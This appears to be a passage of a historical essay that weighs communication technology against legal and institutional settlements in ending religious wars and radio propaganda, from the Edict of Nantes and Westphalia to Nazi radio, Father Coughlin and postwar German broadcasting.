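Henry IV, a Protestant who had converted to Catholicism to secure the French throne, issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598 to end more than three decades of civil wars. The edict let two churches operate under one king, whereas Augsburg had generally given each territory one. According to Macmillan's *A French King Establishes Limited Religious Toleration*, the edict gave French Protestants, known as Huguenots, freedom of conscience throughout the kingdom. They could hold public services where they had regularly held them in 1597, but not in Paris or within five leagues of it. Catholics recovered the churches and income they had lost. Infoplease's *Nantes, Edict of* adds that Huguenots kept control of about 200 towns and that special courts with judges of both faiths heard their cases.

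These terms addressed fear as well as belief. The Huguenots had survived massacres and would not disarm in return for a promise, so they kept their fortified towns. But this protection depended on the king. According to History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598*, repealing the main articles required the high courts to register the change, but the king could withdraw two accompanying decrees at any time, including the one that covered the garrisoned towns. After Louis XIII captured the Huguenot port of La Rochelle in 1628, he took away the fortified towns, and the Huguenots kept a right to worship that they could no longer defend.

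Louis XIV revoked the edict in October 1685. Officials had already lodged soldiers in Huguenot homes to force conversions (Van der Linden, 2022, *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*). The king now banned Protestant services and schools, and forbade Huguenots other than pastors to leave. By 1700 about 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants had escaped anyway. Others worshipped in secret, and some in the Cévennes mountains fought the crown until 1710. Protestants recovered full freedom of worship only after the Revolution of 1789.

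Van der Linden partly blames memories of the earlier wars. The edict's first article had ordered the French to treat the fighting as if it had never happened, but each side handed down its own stories of massacres and sieges. By the 1660s, Catholics and Protestants who had not lived through the wars were citing those crimes to demand retribution.

### Westphalia and the year 1624

The Peace of Westphalia renewed the Augsburg agreement, extended it to Calvinists and repaired several of its faults. The treaty text published by German History in Documents and Images made 1 January 1624 the reference date for Church property, so whoever had held a monastery on that day would keep it unless the churches one day reunited. Protestants would get back a monastery they had taken in 1560 and lost to Catholic troops in 1629, because they had held it in 1624. Seizing Church property therefore no longer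 promised a lasting gain.

The same year also determined which worship each territory kept, so a prince who changed his religion could no longer simply impose the change on his subjects. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the crown of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

During the negotiations, each party proposed whichever date suited it best. Duhamelle reports that nobody knows exactly why the parties settled on 1624. That year may have been acceptable because no one had suggested it at the start and no one knew in detail what they would gain from it.

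The treaty also changed how the diet voted. Suppose 60 members were Catholic and 40 were Protestant. Under majority rule, the Catholics could win every vote on religion, and each bishopric was worth fighting over because it carried a vote. Under the new rule, if Catholics and Protestants disagreed as parties, they had to meet separately and negotiate until they reached a compromise. A majority of 60 to 40 then gave the Catholics no more power over religion than one of 51 to 49. But either party could block a decision for years.

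Subjects whose church had no recognised worship in 1624 could now pray at home and attend services in a neighbouring territory. Guilds could not exclude them, and they could inherit property and have a normal burial, although their ruler could still order them to emigrate. The treaty recognised only the three main churches. It also required officials to stop anyone from attacking the peace in sermons, teaching or writing, so censorship was part of the settlement.

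The peace took effect slowly and unevenly. In 1651 the two sides listed 119 disputed cases and counted only 31 as settled. That year, people feared that Brandenburg and a neighbouring prince would restart the war. In most places, local agreements, the balance of power or inertia decided the outcome, and only a minority applied the 1624 rule strictly. Duhamelle nevertheless accepts Fuchs's argument that the rule helped keep the peace, because it gave both sides a common standard and a sign of each other's good faith. The rule's authority grew during the eighteenth century.

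In 1719 the Catholic ruler of the Palatinate seized the Protestant part of Heidelberg's main church, and Prussia closed a Catholic church at Minden in reply. Courts, political bodies and diplomats contained the quarrel (Milton, 2016, *The Early Eighteenth-Century German Confessional Crisis*), and the ruler gave the church back the following year. A comparable dispute over Protestant churches in Bohemia had helped start the Thirty Years' War in 1618.

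Westphalia's 1624 rule did not protect most Protestants in the emperor's own Austrian and Bohemian lands, and in 1731 and 1732 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants. Part of the harm had shifted from war to the treatment of minorities, who had to conform or leave. Religion also remained a factor in European wars for some time after 1648, as Liberty's *A Turning Point* notes. But the Empire never had another general war between its churches.

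### Newspapers, posts and the dates of the wars

The dates do not fit well with the idea that better communication ended religious war. If it did, better communication should have spread before the wars eased, and peace should have come soonest where communication was best.

| Date | Development | Religious conflict |
|---|---|---|
| By the 1530s | Weekly public post between Brussels and Innsbruck | Wars in the Empire from 1546 and in France from 1562 |
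| 1605 | First printed newspaper, in Strasbourg | Thirty Years War begins 13 years later |
| 1616 to 1618 | New post offices in Hamburg, Erfurt, Nuremberg and Regensburg | War begins in 1618 |
| 1650 | First daily newspaper, in Leipzig | Two years after Westphalia |
| 1665 | First learned journals, in Paris and London | 17 years after Westphalia and 20 years before the revocation in France |

*European Postal Networks* (Schobesberger, Arblaster and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Taxis family built the imperial post for the Habsburgs and then opened it to paying customers. On the main route, the distance between posting houses fell from 35 kilometres to 22, and then to 15 in the early seventeenth century, so riders could change horses more often. The network grew quickly just before the war, and during the war rulers in Brandenburg, Saxony and elsewhere licensed their own posts. The Taxis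 monopoly also made it easier for the government to censor mail, which it first did on a large scale in the 1640s.

Newspapers needed those posts for regular news. Johann Carolus of Strasbourg sold handwritten newsletters and bought a press when he could not keep up with demand, according to Pettegree's *The Birth of the Newspaper*. In December 1605, after twelve weeks of printing, he asked the city council for a local monopoly. His petition is the earliest evidence of a printed newspaper, according to *Jubiläum*, a 400th-anniversary notice. The oldest surviving issues date from 1609, and History of Information's *Johan Carolus's "Relation," the First Printed European Newspaper or Newsbook* records a second paper at Wolfenbüttel that year.

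Strasbourg and Wolfenbüttel were both in the Empire, where the worst of the wars followed. In England, weekly papers carrying domestic news first appeared in November 1641, and civil war broke out in August 1642. There is little sign that newspapers prevented wars. The timing does not show that they caused wars either, because people want more news when a war is coming.

The best case for technology is that it helped people to negotiate peace and keep it. Behringer (2006) argues in *Communications Revolutions* that faster communication drove the development of newspapers, public politics and modern diplomacy. The Westphalian delegates negotiated for years in two small cities while their rulers waited in Vienna, Paris, Madrid and Stockholm. Without regular mail, the talks would have been slower and might have failed. Printed copies of the treaty then let lawyers across the Empire argue from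 the same text. The post and the press were useful because there was a treaty to negotiate and enforce, which supports the joint version of the claim. Behringer adds that faster communication also changed warfare, and generals could use the same post roads as diplomats.

Print also carried arguments for toleration. In 1554, after Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresy, Sebastian Castellio published a collection of writings against killing heretics. Pierre Bayle and John Locke wrote their defences of toleration in the Dutch Republic around the time Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes. These books probably helped later generations see toleration as right in itself and not only as a truce. But Castellio's book had no visible effect on the bargain at Augsburg a year later, and Bayle and Locke wrote decades after Westphalia. The English translation of Locke's *Letter Concerning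 Toleration* appeared in autumn 1689, months after Parliament passed the Toleration Act, which allowed most Protestants outside the Church of England to worship publicly.

The decline of witch trials is better evidence for print. In 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee anonymously published a book attacking the trials, arguing that torture could make almost anyone confess. Later critics of witch-hunting drew on it. But courts mattered at least as much. By 1624 the high court in Paris had made appeals automatic in witchcraft cases, and it overturned most of the death sentences that reached it. Printed arguments could persuade judges, but the accused also needed a judge with the authority to overrule the local court.

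Print could also make religious conflict worse after the settlements. Van der Linden describes how news reports and illustrated propaganda about the Huguenots' suffering spread across Protestant Europe and helped William III, the Dutch leader who became king of England, build an alliance against France. The war that followed, from 1689 to 1697, did not restore the edict. But smuggled printed sermons helped the Huguenots who stayed in France keep their church alive.

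### Exhaustion and stronger states

Exhaustion, the simplest rival explanation, helps explain why the Thirty Years' War ended but not why the peace lasted. Some areas of Germany lost more than half their people, according to the archived encyclopedia article *Thirty Years' War*. Those losses surely made a compromise more attractive, and Schilling agrees that Westphalia was partly a peace of exhaustion. But populations recover, and people who remember a war die. Not every power was too tired for war even in 1648, since France and Spain kept fighting each other until 1659. In France, the memory of the religious wars eventually helped to revive persecution.

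Rulers also became better able to stop their subjects from fighting. Schilling explains that early modern states gradually took away the power of nobles, cities and churches to use force independently. Without private armies, nobles could not start religious wars, whatever they read. A blog post on Westphalia (Oxford University Press, 2014) places the peace in the middle of a wider period of unrest, from 1640 to 1668, which ended with central government victorious in several major powers.

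But a strong state could use its power against a minority as easily as it could keep the peace. Louis XIV had a far stronger army and administration than Henry IV, and he used them to end coexistence. In the Empire, central authority stayed fairly weak after 1648, yet the religious settlement lasted until the Empire was near its end. Stronger governments help explain why private religious armies disappeared, but not why some rulers tolerated dissenters and others drove them out.

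### Presses without a settlement

France after 1685 is a fairly good test of whether technology alone could bring religious peace, because it had plenty of presses but no settlement. It also had a weekly newspaper, a learned journal and a public post. When Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes, only an early form of the post existed there. Persecution and armed revolt still returned once Louis XIV withdrew the edict's legal protection. The comparison is imperfect because Louis chose when to withdraw it, after years of weakening the Huguenots, but it shows that modern communications were not enough to protect them.

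Switzerland gives a similar result. Basel, Zürich and Geneva were important printing centres, yet Catholic and Protestant cantons fought in 1656 and again in 1712, partly over how to run districts they governed jointly. A settlement from 1531 favoured the Catholics in those districts. The peace of 1712 gave both churches equal standing there, and the cantons did not fight another war along religious lines until 1847. The Protestants had won the war of 1712, so their greater power may also have deterred further fighting.

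Settlements in places with few presses can help show whether law could end religious conflict without much help from technology. In 1573 Poland's nobles promised not to shed one another's blood over religion, and they avoided a civil war like the one in France. But Poland had fewer presses, so its nobles may also have had less printed polemic to inflame them, and we cannot tell whether the promise or the scarcity of print kept the peace. Bohemia is better evidence because its religious wars came before printing. In 1485, when printing had barely reached the country, its Catholics and the followers of Jan Hus made a further peace that let each parish keep its own form of worship. The agreement held for decades, so a legal settlement could end at least one religious conflict without help from newspapers or public postal services.

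These are single cases, and historians chose them knowing how they turned out. Wayne te Brake's *Religious War and Religious Peace in Early Modern Europe* (reviewed by van Ittersum, 2018) makes a broader comparison. Te Brake sorts settlements by whether rulers included or excluded dissenters, and by how much religious identity mattered in public politics. He finds them messy, but with recognisable patterns. His categories do not separate places with many presses from places with few, so they cannot measure what each factor contributed. A statistical test would be hard to design, because rulers made settlements where the fighting was worst.

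### Licensing and its cost

Adrian Johns described a different problem, the unreliability of early print. In England, the main institution controlling the print trade was the Stationers' Company, a guild of London printers and booksellers chartered by the crown in 1557. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it. Members also gained a near monopoly on printing, and in return the Company searched workshops for illegal books on the crown's behalf.

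The register made it harder for one London printer to steal another's book, but the officials who licensed books checked for heresy and sedition, not accuracy. Monopoly did not guarantee careful work either. In 1631 the king's printers left the "not" out of the seventh commandment, so their Bible told readers to commit adultery. They were fined, but only after copies had gone on sale.

Press control in England collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the royal court that enforced it, and the number of pamphlets surged as the country moved towards civil war. Parliament restored licensing in 1643 and passed a new licensing act in 1662. That act lapsed for good in 1695, after the House of Commons objected mainly to the Stationers' Company's monopoly and the act's vague wording, rather than defending freedom of speech as a principle.

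Press licensing in England collapsed in 1641 and again in 1695. Civil war broke out within about a year of the first collapse. After the second, newspapers multiplied and printers set up in provincial towns, but England did not return to religious civil war. The risings of 1715 and 1745, which tried to restore a Catholic branch of the royal family, were much smaller than the wars of the 1640s. By 1695 the Toleration Act had given most Protestant dissenters less reason to fight, and Parliament had a more secure place in government. Licensing had collapsed in 1641 because the political system was already breaking down, so the loss of censorship may have done little to cause the war.

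Censorship did serious harm. In 1664 the government hanged, drew and quartered the printer John Twyn for printing a book that defended rebellion. A decree of 1637 had limited the number of master printers to twenty. If competition lowered prices in England, as Dittmar and Seabold found it did in earlier printing cities, that limit made books more expensive. Nobody can count the books that authors never wrote because they expected a licenser to refuse them. Even after licensing ended, the government could still prosecute printers for what they had published, and in 1719 it hanged the young printer John Matthews for treason.

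Dewar (1998) wrote in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that societies which regulated the press suffered compared with those that did not. This is plausible for the harshest censorship, but England licensed books for most of the seventeenth century and still became a centre of the new science. Newton's *Principia* of 1687 carries a licence from Samuel Pepys, then president of the Royal Society, a body of scientists in London. Censors who cared mostly about religion and politics could leave physics alone. Countries that controlled the press also differed from their neighbours in wealth, schooling and government.

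### Copyright, reference books and journals

The end of licensing left English booksellers without a reliable way to stop unauthorised copies. They lobbied Parliament, which passed the Statute of Anne in 1710. The act gave authors, or the booksellers who bought their rights, the sole right to print a new book for 14 years. An author still alive then got another 14. Rights holders of books already in print got 21 years. For the first time, English law protected a printed text without requiring a censor to approve it.

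Copyright gave a bookseller a reason to pay for a careful edition, because rivals could no longer legally undercut it with a bad copy. Printers in Dublin could still reprint London books, because the act did not cover Ireland. Copyright did not require books to be true, so it probably did more to make their text reliable than to make their claims reliable.

Readers also had too many books to choose from. *A Revolution in Information?* (Blair and Fitzgerald, 2014) shows that scholars were complaining about this by the mid-sixteenth century. In 1566 the French jurist Jean Bodin wrote that a lifetime was barely enough to read the existing works of history. Knowledge was growing too. The most comprehensive book on plants covered about 500 kinds around 1550, while the best one in 1630 listed 6,000.

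Scholars responded with alphabetical indexes, tables of contents, dictionaries, collections of extracts and, after 1680, collections of book reviews. These aids are the clearest success for technique in the early history of print. An index needs no treaty or court, and a reader can see at once whether it works. Scholars were also building on the work of scribes, who had developed many such aids before Gutenberg. But an index does not help a reader judge whether the statements it lists are correct, and a compiler who copied from a bad book spread its mistakes to new readers.

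Blair and Fitzgerald do not think the press alone caused the overload. Renaissance scholars knew how many ancient works had disappeared, so they tried to save everything. Conrad Gessner, who published a catalogue of all known works in the learned languages in 1545, praised printing for preserving literature, but he thought this depended on someone paying for libraries to keep the books.

Learned journals gave scientists a regular place to publish findings and dispute them. Scholars had previously relied heavily on letters, which friends copied and passed on. Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, began the *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665, two months after a French journal started in Paris. The Society licensed it, but he chose the contents and ran it as his own business. A dated journal made it easier to establish who had found something first, and readers could reply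 in a later issue. Society members also watched experiments at their meetings, so a report could name witnesses.

None of this was yet peer review. A medical society in Edinburgh announced in the 1730s that it would send papers to the members who knew most about the subject. The Royal Society took charge of the *Transactions* only in 1752, after a critic mocked the poor quality of the journal's papers. It set up a committee to vote on what to print. The Society began asking referees for regular written reports in 1832, 167 years after the journal's first issue.

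## Radio propaganda and its regulation, 1920 to 1950

When regular radio broadcasting began around 1920, one person could speak to people in thousands of homes at once, including people who could not read. A pamphlet, by contrast, had to be carried to town and needed someone there who could read it. In Germany, radio subscriptions rose from almost none in 1924 to nearly five million by the end of 1933, in a population of 65 million, and several people usually listened to each set. In the United States, the share of families with a radio rose from zero to about 40 per cent during the 1920s and reached about 80 per cent by 1940.

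Radio was also harder than print to leave unregulated, because nearby stations transmitting on the same frequency interfere with each other, and listeners may hear neither. A city could have as many presses as its readers would pay for, but there were few usable frequencies, so someone had to decide who could broadcast. Books stayed readable after English press licensing lapsed in 1695, but radio soon became unintelligible when no one allocated frequencies. Governments therefore needed some institution to run radio and had to choose what kind.

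### Who controlled the stations

The US Radio Act of 1912 required broadcasters to have a licence, but in July 1926 the attorney general advised that the government had no power to choose their frequencies. Kahn (1984), in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, dates the act's breakdown to that opinion. Stations moved to better frequencies, raised their power and drowned one another out until Congress passed a new Radio Act in February 1927. Under that law, the public owned the airwaves and private stations received licences to use them in the public interest (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Radio Act of 1927*). A station that gave time to one candidate for office had to offer rivals the same opportunity.

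The Communications Act of 1934 passed these powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A clause of the act, reproduced in govinfo's *Censorship*, denied the commission any power to censor programmes. But the commission could still refuse to renew a licence, which gave station owners good reason to be careful. In 1931 its predecessor had closed the Los Angeles station of Robert Shuler, a Methodist preacher who used it to attack Catholics, Jews and city officials, and a federal court upheld the decision.

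Britain chose a broadcasting monopoly, which gave both demagogues and dissenters little access to the air. Radio manufacturers founded the British Broadcasting Company in 1922, and a public corporation, the BBC, replaced it under royal charter on 1 January 1927. Listeners paid for the BBC through a licence fee and a board of governors ran it, so ministers did not manage its daily programming. But the government kept the power to order or forbid a broadcast, and the BBC was often cautious without being told to be. During the General Strike of 1926, the old company kept the Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald off the air. In the 1930s, the BBC gave Winston Churchill few chances to attack government policy on India or rearmament.

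German radio was closer to the state from the start. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, describe how the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924. A single news agency soon produced all their political news, and the state bought a majority stake in it and required its editors to follow the official line. From 1926 a regulation banned all political content, and stations carried concerts, plays, lectures and sport.

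That changed in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against Germany's reparations for the First World War. The government campaigned against them on the radio and continued to broadcast political news and speeches afterwards. It gave airtime to most parties, but none to the Communists and little to the Nazis, whose politicians appeared on German radio only four times between 1923 and 29 January 1933. The next day Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the stations. In the five weeks before the election of March 1933, Nazi officials appeared 28 times, and Hitler spoke 16 times.

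### Radio and the Nazi vote

Because control of the stations changed so abruptly, Adena and colleagues could study the same transmitters under two opposed governments. They used a computer model of terrain and transmitter power to estimate radio reception in each of more than 900 districts. Then they compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with strong and weak signals.

Much of Germany is flat, so reception depended largely on distance to a transmitter, and engineers had put the transmitters near big cities. City voters differed from country voters in many ways, so the researchers compared districts within the same region and allowed for population, distance to the nearest large city, religion, occupation, unemployment and votes cast in 1924, before most people had access to radio. They also checked that reception had no link to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical.

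| Election | Political content of radio | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | 2.6% | No clear difference |
| September 1930 | For the government, Nazis excluded | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis, opponents excluded | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The figures in the last column come from a simple calculation. In 1930, each additional percentage point of households predicted to subscribe to radio reduced the Nazis' gain by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted subscription rate of 18.76 per cent, so radio cost the Nazis about

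0.217 × 18.76 = 4.1 percentage points.

The equivalent calculation for 1933 is 0.128 × 22.83, or 2.9 points in the Nazis' favour. Both calculations assume the pattern continues down to a district with no listeners. No such district existed, so the totals are less certain than the direction of the effect.

The reversal is the best evidence that programmes, and not some other feature of well-connected districts, changed the vote. If people near transmitters had disliked the Nazis more to begin with, their districts should have resisted in 1933 as well. The result also held with each district's signal fixed at its strength in a single year, so new transmitters do not explain it. However, the Nazis may have had more voters left to win in 1933 in places where they had gained less in 1930.

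The government's broadcasts seem to have been more persuasive than Hitler's first campaign. Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed set, the government dissuaded about 37 per cent of those it could have dissuaded from voting for extremists in 1930. The Nazis won over about 10 per cent of those they could have won over in 1933. Their campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who were less likely to own a radio. Putting voters off a party is also easier than winning them over to one, because a voter who is put off can stay at home.

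Radio did not create the Nazi movement. The party's vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932 while radio mostly worked against it, and Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among a few politicians. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. The estimated 2.9 points that radio added to the Nazi vote in March 1933 may have mattered more. The Nazis and their nationalist allies, who won 8 per cent, together had a narrow majority. Without radio, they would have had about 49 per cent. Even so, the law that let Hitler rule by decree needed two-thirds of parliament, which he got by arresting Communists and winning over the Catholic Centre Party.

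### Antisemitic broadcasts

Elections no longer measured opinion after 1933, so Adena and colleagues looked at how people treated their Jewish neighbours. They counted the antisemitic letters that people in each city sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and the Jews deported up to 1942. Before deportation became systematic, many cases began when a neighbour denounced someone to the police.

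A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21 per cent more deportations, from an average of about 12 per city, and 22 per cent more letters, from an average of fewer than two. Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, probably because party officials organised those attacks and did not depend on public enthusiasm.

The effect of radio differed sharply between cities. Earlier research had found that German cities where Jews were massacred during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 were still more antisemitic in the twentieth century than cities that had a Jewish community but no massacre. In cities with a massacre, the effect of radio was roughly three times the average, but in those without one, a stronger signal was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters.

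The researchers suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false thought worse of the regime for making them. If radio had only signalled that the authorities would tolerate persecution, it should have encouraged antisemites everywhere and discouraged nobody. The backlash implies that the broadcasts changed some people's minds, in both directions. But a massacre six centuries earlier is an indirect measure of what people believed in 1937, and cities that avoided one may have differed in other ways.

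Radio both helped and harmed German democracy within a few years, depending on who ran it, and it did the most damage where listeners were already inclined to agree with its propaganda, so it is difficult to blame the technology alone. But without broadcasting, a new government could not have spoken daily to millions of homes within a week of taking office.

### The risk in state control

Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air helped protect democracy. The 1930 result supports this, but the exclusion worked because the state already controlled political news. In the second half of 1932, the government tightened that control by placing the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordering every station to carry a daily "Government Hour" for ministers. When the Nazis entered government in January 1933, they took over a system that their opponents had built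 to deliver the government's message, so they did not have to buy stations or win over their owners.

The Nazis restricted newspapers from February 1933 but took until the summer to close all the independent ones. Radio broadcasts began to favor them within days, in time for the March election. The same broadcasting system that had reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 thus made it easier for the Nazis to spread propaganda in 1933.

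Private ownership might not have prevented the Nazi capture of German radio. Alfred Hugenberg, the nationalist politician who joined Hitler's cabinet, owned a large share of the German press and film industry, and the Nazis used police and street violence against owners who resisted. Central control probably made the capture of radio faster and easier but did not determine whether it would happen.

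### Father Coughlin and the 1936 election

In the United States, the demagogue Charles Coughlin reached a mass audience without help from the state. A Catholic priest near Detroit, he began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics when the Depression came. The CBS network carried him nationally from 1930, then dropped him a year later when he refused to moderate his attacks on bankers. He then bought time from individual stations. By 1936 he was on 33 stations and had about 30 million weekly listeners.

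Coughlin had supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, but by 1936 he was calling the president a liar controlled by bankers and communists. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote that year. Coughlin's stations were mostly in large northern cities, so simply comparing listeners with non-listeners would be misleading. Wang calculated each county's signal twice, first with the real landscape and then as if the earth were smooth. The difference between the two signal estimates depends on hills between the county and the transmitter, so two counties equally far from a station could get different reception for reasons unrelated to politics.

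Outside the South, where Coughlin had no stations, a one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of his signal lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about 2.4 percentage points, with most of those votes going to the Republicans. In the most Catholic counties, the loss was about 3.4 points. The loss can be attributed to Coughlin's programme rather than to radio in general, because the strength of his 1936 signal did not predict how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932, and stations that did not carry him had no comparable effect.

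In the American Economic Association's interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang estimated that Coughlin persuaded about 28 per cent of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, compared with 11 per cent in an earlier study of Fox News. He was less persuasive in counties where more people could read. But Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, and he would have lost only one more, New Hampshire, if reception of Coughlin's broadcasts had been one standard deviation better in every state.

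Coughlin did more harm after losing that election. By 1938 he was openly antisemitic, and he described the Nazi attacks on Jews that November as a defence against communism. Cities where his radio signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1939 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Counties with better reception also bought fewer war bonds in 1944, four years after his broadcasts ended.

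### How Coughlin lost his stations

When CBS stopped carrying Coughlin in 1931, he moved to independent stations and his audience kept growing, a clear case of displacement. Getting him off the air required many competing stations to refuse him at about the same time.

The New York station WMCA stopped carrying Father Charles Coughlin after his broadcast of November 1938. Heinl Radio Business Letter's *NAB Backs WMCA in Coughlin Case; FCC Silent* (1938) reported that the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, had taken the station's side while the regulator made no comment. On 11 July 1939 the association adopted a code that barred members from selling time for controversial issues except in election campaigns (National Association of Broadcasters, 1939). Stations were to give such time free and share it fairly. The association argued mainly that the richest speakers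 would otherwise buy up the public forum. The code also banned attacks on anyone's race or religion.

The code did not name Coughlin, but few people doubted that it was aimed at him. Officials of the association said that same week that he would probably be its first test, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency report *Coughlin Programs Face First Test Under Radio Code on Controversial Issues*. His agent offered stations another year of programmes and promised a patriotic "neutrality sermon" that would attack no race or creed. The trade magazine *Broadcasting* reported that most of the committee overseeing the code still thought the rule excluded him, though stations could honour existing contracts until they expired.

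Coughlin went off the air in the spring of 1940 and tried to return that October. JTA's *Air Code Gives Coughlin Difficulty in Finding Outlets for Radio Talks* (1940) reported that no New York station would take him and that probably only small, outlying stations would. His agent offered recordings to stations that could not carry him live, but the attempt to return failed. His newspaper continued until 1942, when the government barred it from the mail under the Espionage Act and his Church superiors ordered him out of politics.

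The association called this a triumph of self-regulation and said it had put no pressure on stations. Its account is only partly convincing. Broadcasting (1939) reported that the *Chicago Tribune*, whose owners also ran a radio station, complained of the FCC's "stranglehold" over every licensed broadcaster. The commission never ordered anyone to drop Coughlin, but a station that depended on it for a licence had reason to avoid trouble. A trade rule, a licensing system, a wartime law and a bishop all contributed to his removal, but no new device did.

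The rule that helped remove Coughlin also silenced people who had done no harm. Trade unions had to buy time to reach the public, and the United Rubber Workers complained in 1939 that an Ohio station had refused to sell them any. John Patt, an executive of Coughlin's home station in Detroit, called the code a step towards censorship, but JTA's *Civil Liberties Union Defends Radio Code* pointed out that the same station had recently refused to let a Unitarian minister reply to Coughlin. In June 1945, when the rule was about six years old, the FCC decided that a blanket refusal to sell time for controversial issues was against the public interest. NAB Reports' *NAB Code Provision Jeopardized* (1945) warned that the decision might undermine the code.

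Coughlin's influence outlasted his removal from the air. Wang found that counties that had the best reception of his broadcasts in 1936 still gave Roosevelt fewer votes in 1940 and 1944. The effect on the Democratic vote dropped sharply after Roosevelt died in 1945, but it did not disappear until 1972.

### Jamming and foreign broadcasts

Governments also tried to stop propaganda from crossing borders. In 1936 the League of Nations sponsored a treaty in which states promised not to broadcast incitement to war or false news likely to damage international peace. It came into force in 1938, but Germany, Italy and Japan, the countries that most worried its supporters, did not join.

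Jamming is the obvious technical alternative, in which an operator transmits noise on the same frequency as an unwelcome programme until listeners give up. It needs no agreement from the other side, but it blocks accurate news as effectively as lies. Dictatorships relied on it most. According to *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020), Italy's Fascist government set aside 60 million lire in 1940 for jamming stations in the main towns. Britain generally answered German propaganda with its own programmes instead of jamming it.

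The Fascists used penalties as well as jamming to stop Italians from listening to the BBC. From 1941 listeners risked two months in prison, a fine of 1,000 lire and the loss of their radio. One Fascist police report proposed confiscating sets or forcing them to receive a single Italian station. Many people listened anyway. In a survey in Sicily in late 1943, 61 per cent said they had listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. The Allies conducted the survey just after conquering the island, so some people may have given the answer they thought the Allies wanted.

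The BBC's foreign broadcasts were another kind of technological countermeasure, one that gave listeners a rival source. Gagliarducci and colleagues studied their effect in Italy from 1943 to 1945, when German troops occupied much of the country and Italian partisans fought them. BBC signals reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots alter that layer, so reception changed from month to month and by different amounts in different towns. Because nobody could control sunspots, these changes created an unusually clean natural experiment.

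No one recorded partisan activity town by town, so the researchers counted violent reprisals by German and Fascist forces against partisans and civilians. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger raised the number of reprisals by almost three times relative to the monthly average. The count measures partisan activity only indirectly, and it also reflects the harm that resistance brought on Italians, since every incident had at least one Italian victim.

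The broadcasts seem to have worked by coordinating people who were already fighting. After the news, announcers read out coded sentences, such as "The hen laid an egg", to tell particular groups about arms drops, bombing raids or troop movements. The effect appeared in the same month as good reception and did not build up over time. It was strongest when a nearby city was about to be liberated. Areas where BBC reception had been good did not vote differently in 1946, and Allied stations in southern Italy that broadcast mainly propaganda had no measurable effect.

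This result is awkward for the optimists' claim. Foreign radio did weaken an oppressive occupation, but as a military signal and not by correcting what people believed. Its effect also depended on partisan brigades, Allied aircraft and a public broadcaster that listeners trusted. In Germany, according to research that Gagliarducci and colleagues cite, BBC reception made Allied bombing more likely to provoke acts of treason such as deliberate slow working. But Nazi radio ended only when Allied armies captured the transmitters in 1945, which fits neither the strong nor the joint version of the claim.

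### Rebuilding German radio

The Allies controlled every German station in 1945 and could have handed them to the new German authorities. Many German politicians wanted something like the pre-Nazi system, with a strong role for government and the post office. The western Allies refused because they had seen how quickly Hitler took that system over, and their refusal helped to keep radio propaganda from coming back.

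The Americans set up separate public broadcasters in Bavaria, Hesse, Bremen and the Stuttgart area. The French set up one for their zone, and the British, who were less keen on small units, created a single large station in Hamburg, modelled on the BBC. By 1949 German laws or Allied ordinances had made these stations self-governing public corporations, funded by listeners' fees. Their supervisory councils typically included churches, trade unions, universities and other groups as well as politicians, so that no party could easily control them all. In 1950 the stations formed a joint association, ARD, to share programmes and costs.

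Political parties soon competed for influence on the councils, and a station that has to satisfy every organised group may neglect people who belong to none. But the arrangement survived Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's attempt to launch a television channel under federal control. The Constitutional Court stopped him in 1961, ruling that broadcasting was a matter for the states and had to remain independent of government.

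East Germany gives a rough comparison. It began with the same kinds of transmitter and receiver as West Germany, and its people had heard the same Nazi programmes. The Soviet authorities built a centralised broadcasting system there, and the ruling party used it for propaganda for four decades. The East was a dictatorship, so its broadcasting rules were not the only difference. But the two states had much the same technology, so technology cannot explain why their radio diverged.

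### Television as a successor

Television arrived too late to have ended either case. Few American homes had a set when Coughlin lost his stations in 1940, and regular West German television began only in 1952. Nazi Germany had started a television service in Berlin in 1935, but it reached a tiny audience, and the regime controlled it as it controlled radio.

Where television did spread, lawmakers and broadcasters extended the existing radio rules to it. American regulators mostly applied the radio provisions of the 1934 act, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934* explains. The industry's Television Code of 1952 borrowed from its radio code, according to Anderson's study of how the television code changed. If television carried less incitement than radio had in the 1930s, these rules explain the difference at least as well as the addition of pictures does.

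Television, then a new medium, helped expose Senator Joseph McCarthy as a demagogue by broadcasting the hearings of 1954. But one study cited by Gagliarducci and colleagues found that West German television increased support for the East German dictatorship, mostly because it kept people entertained.

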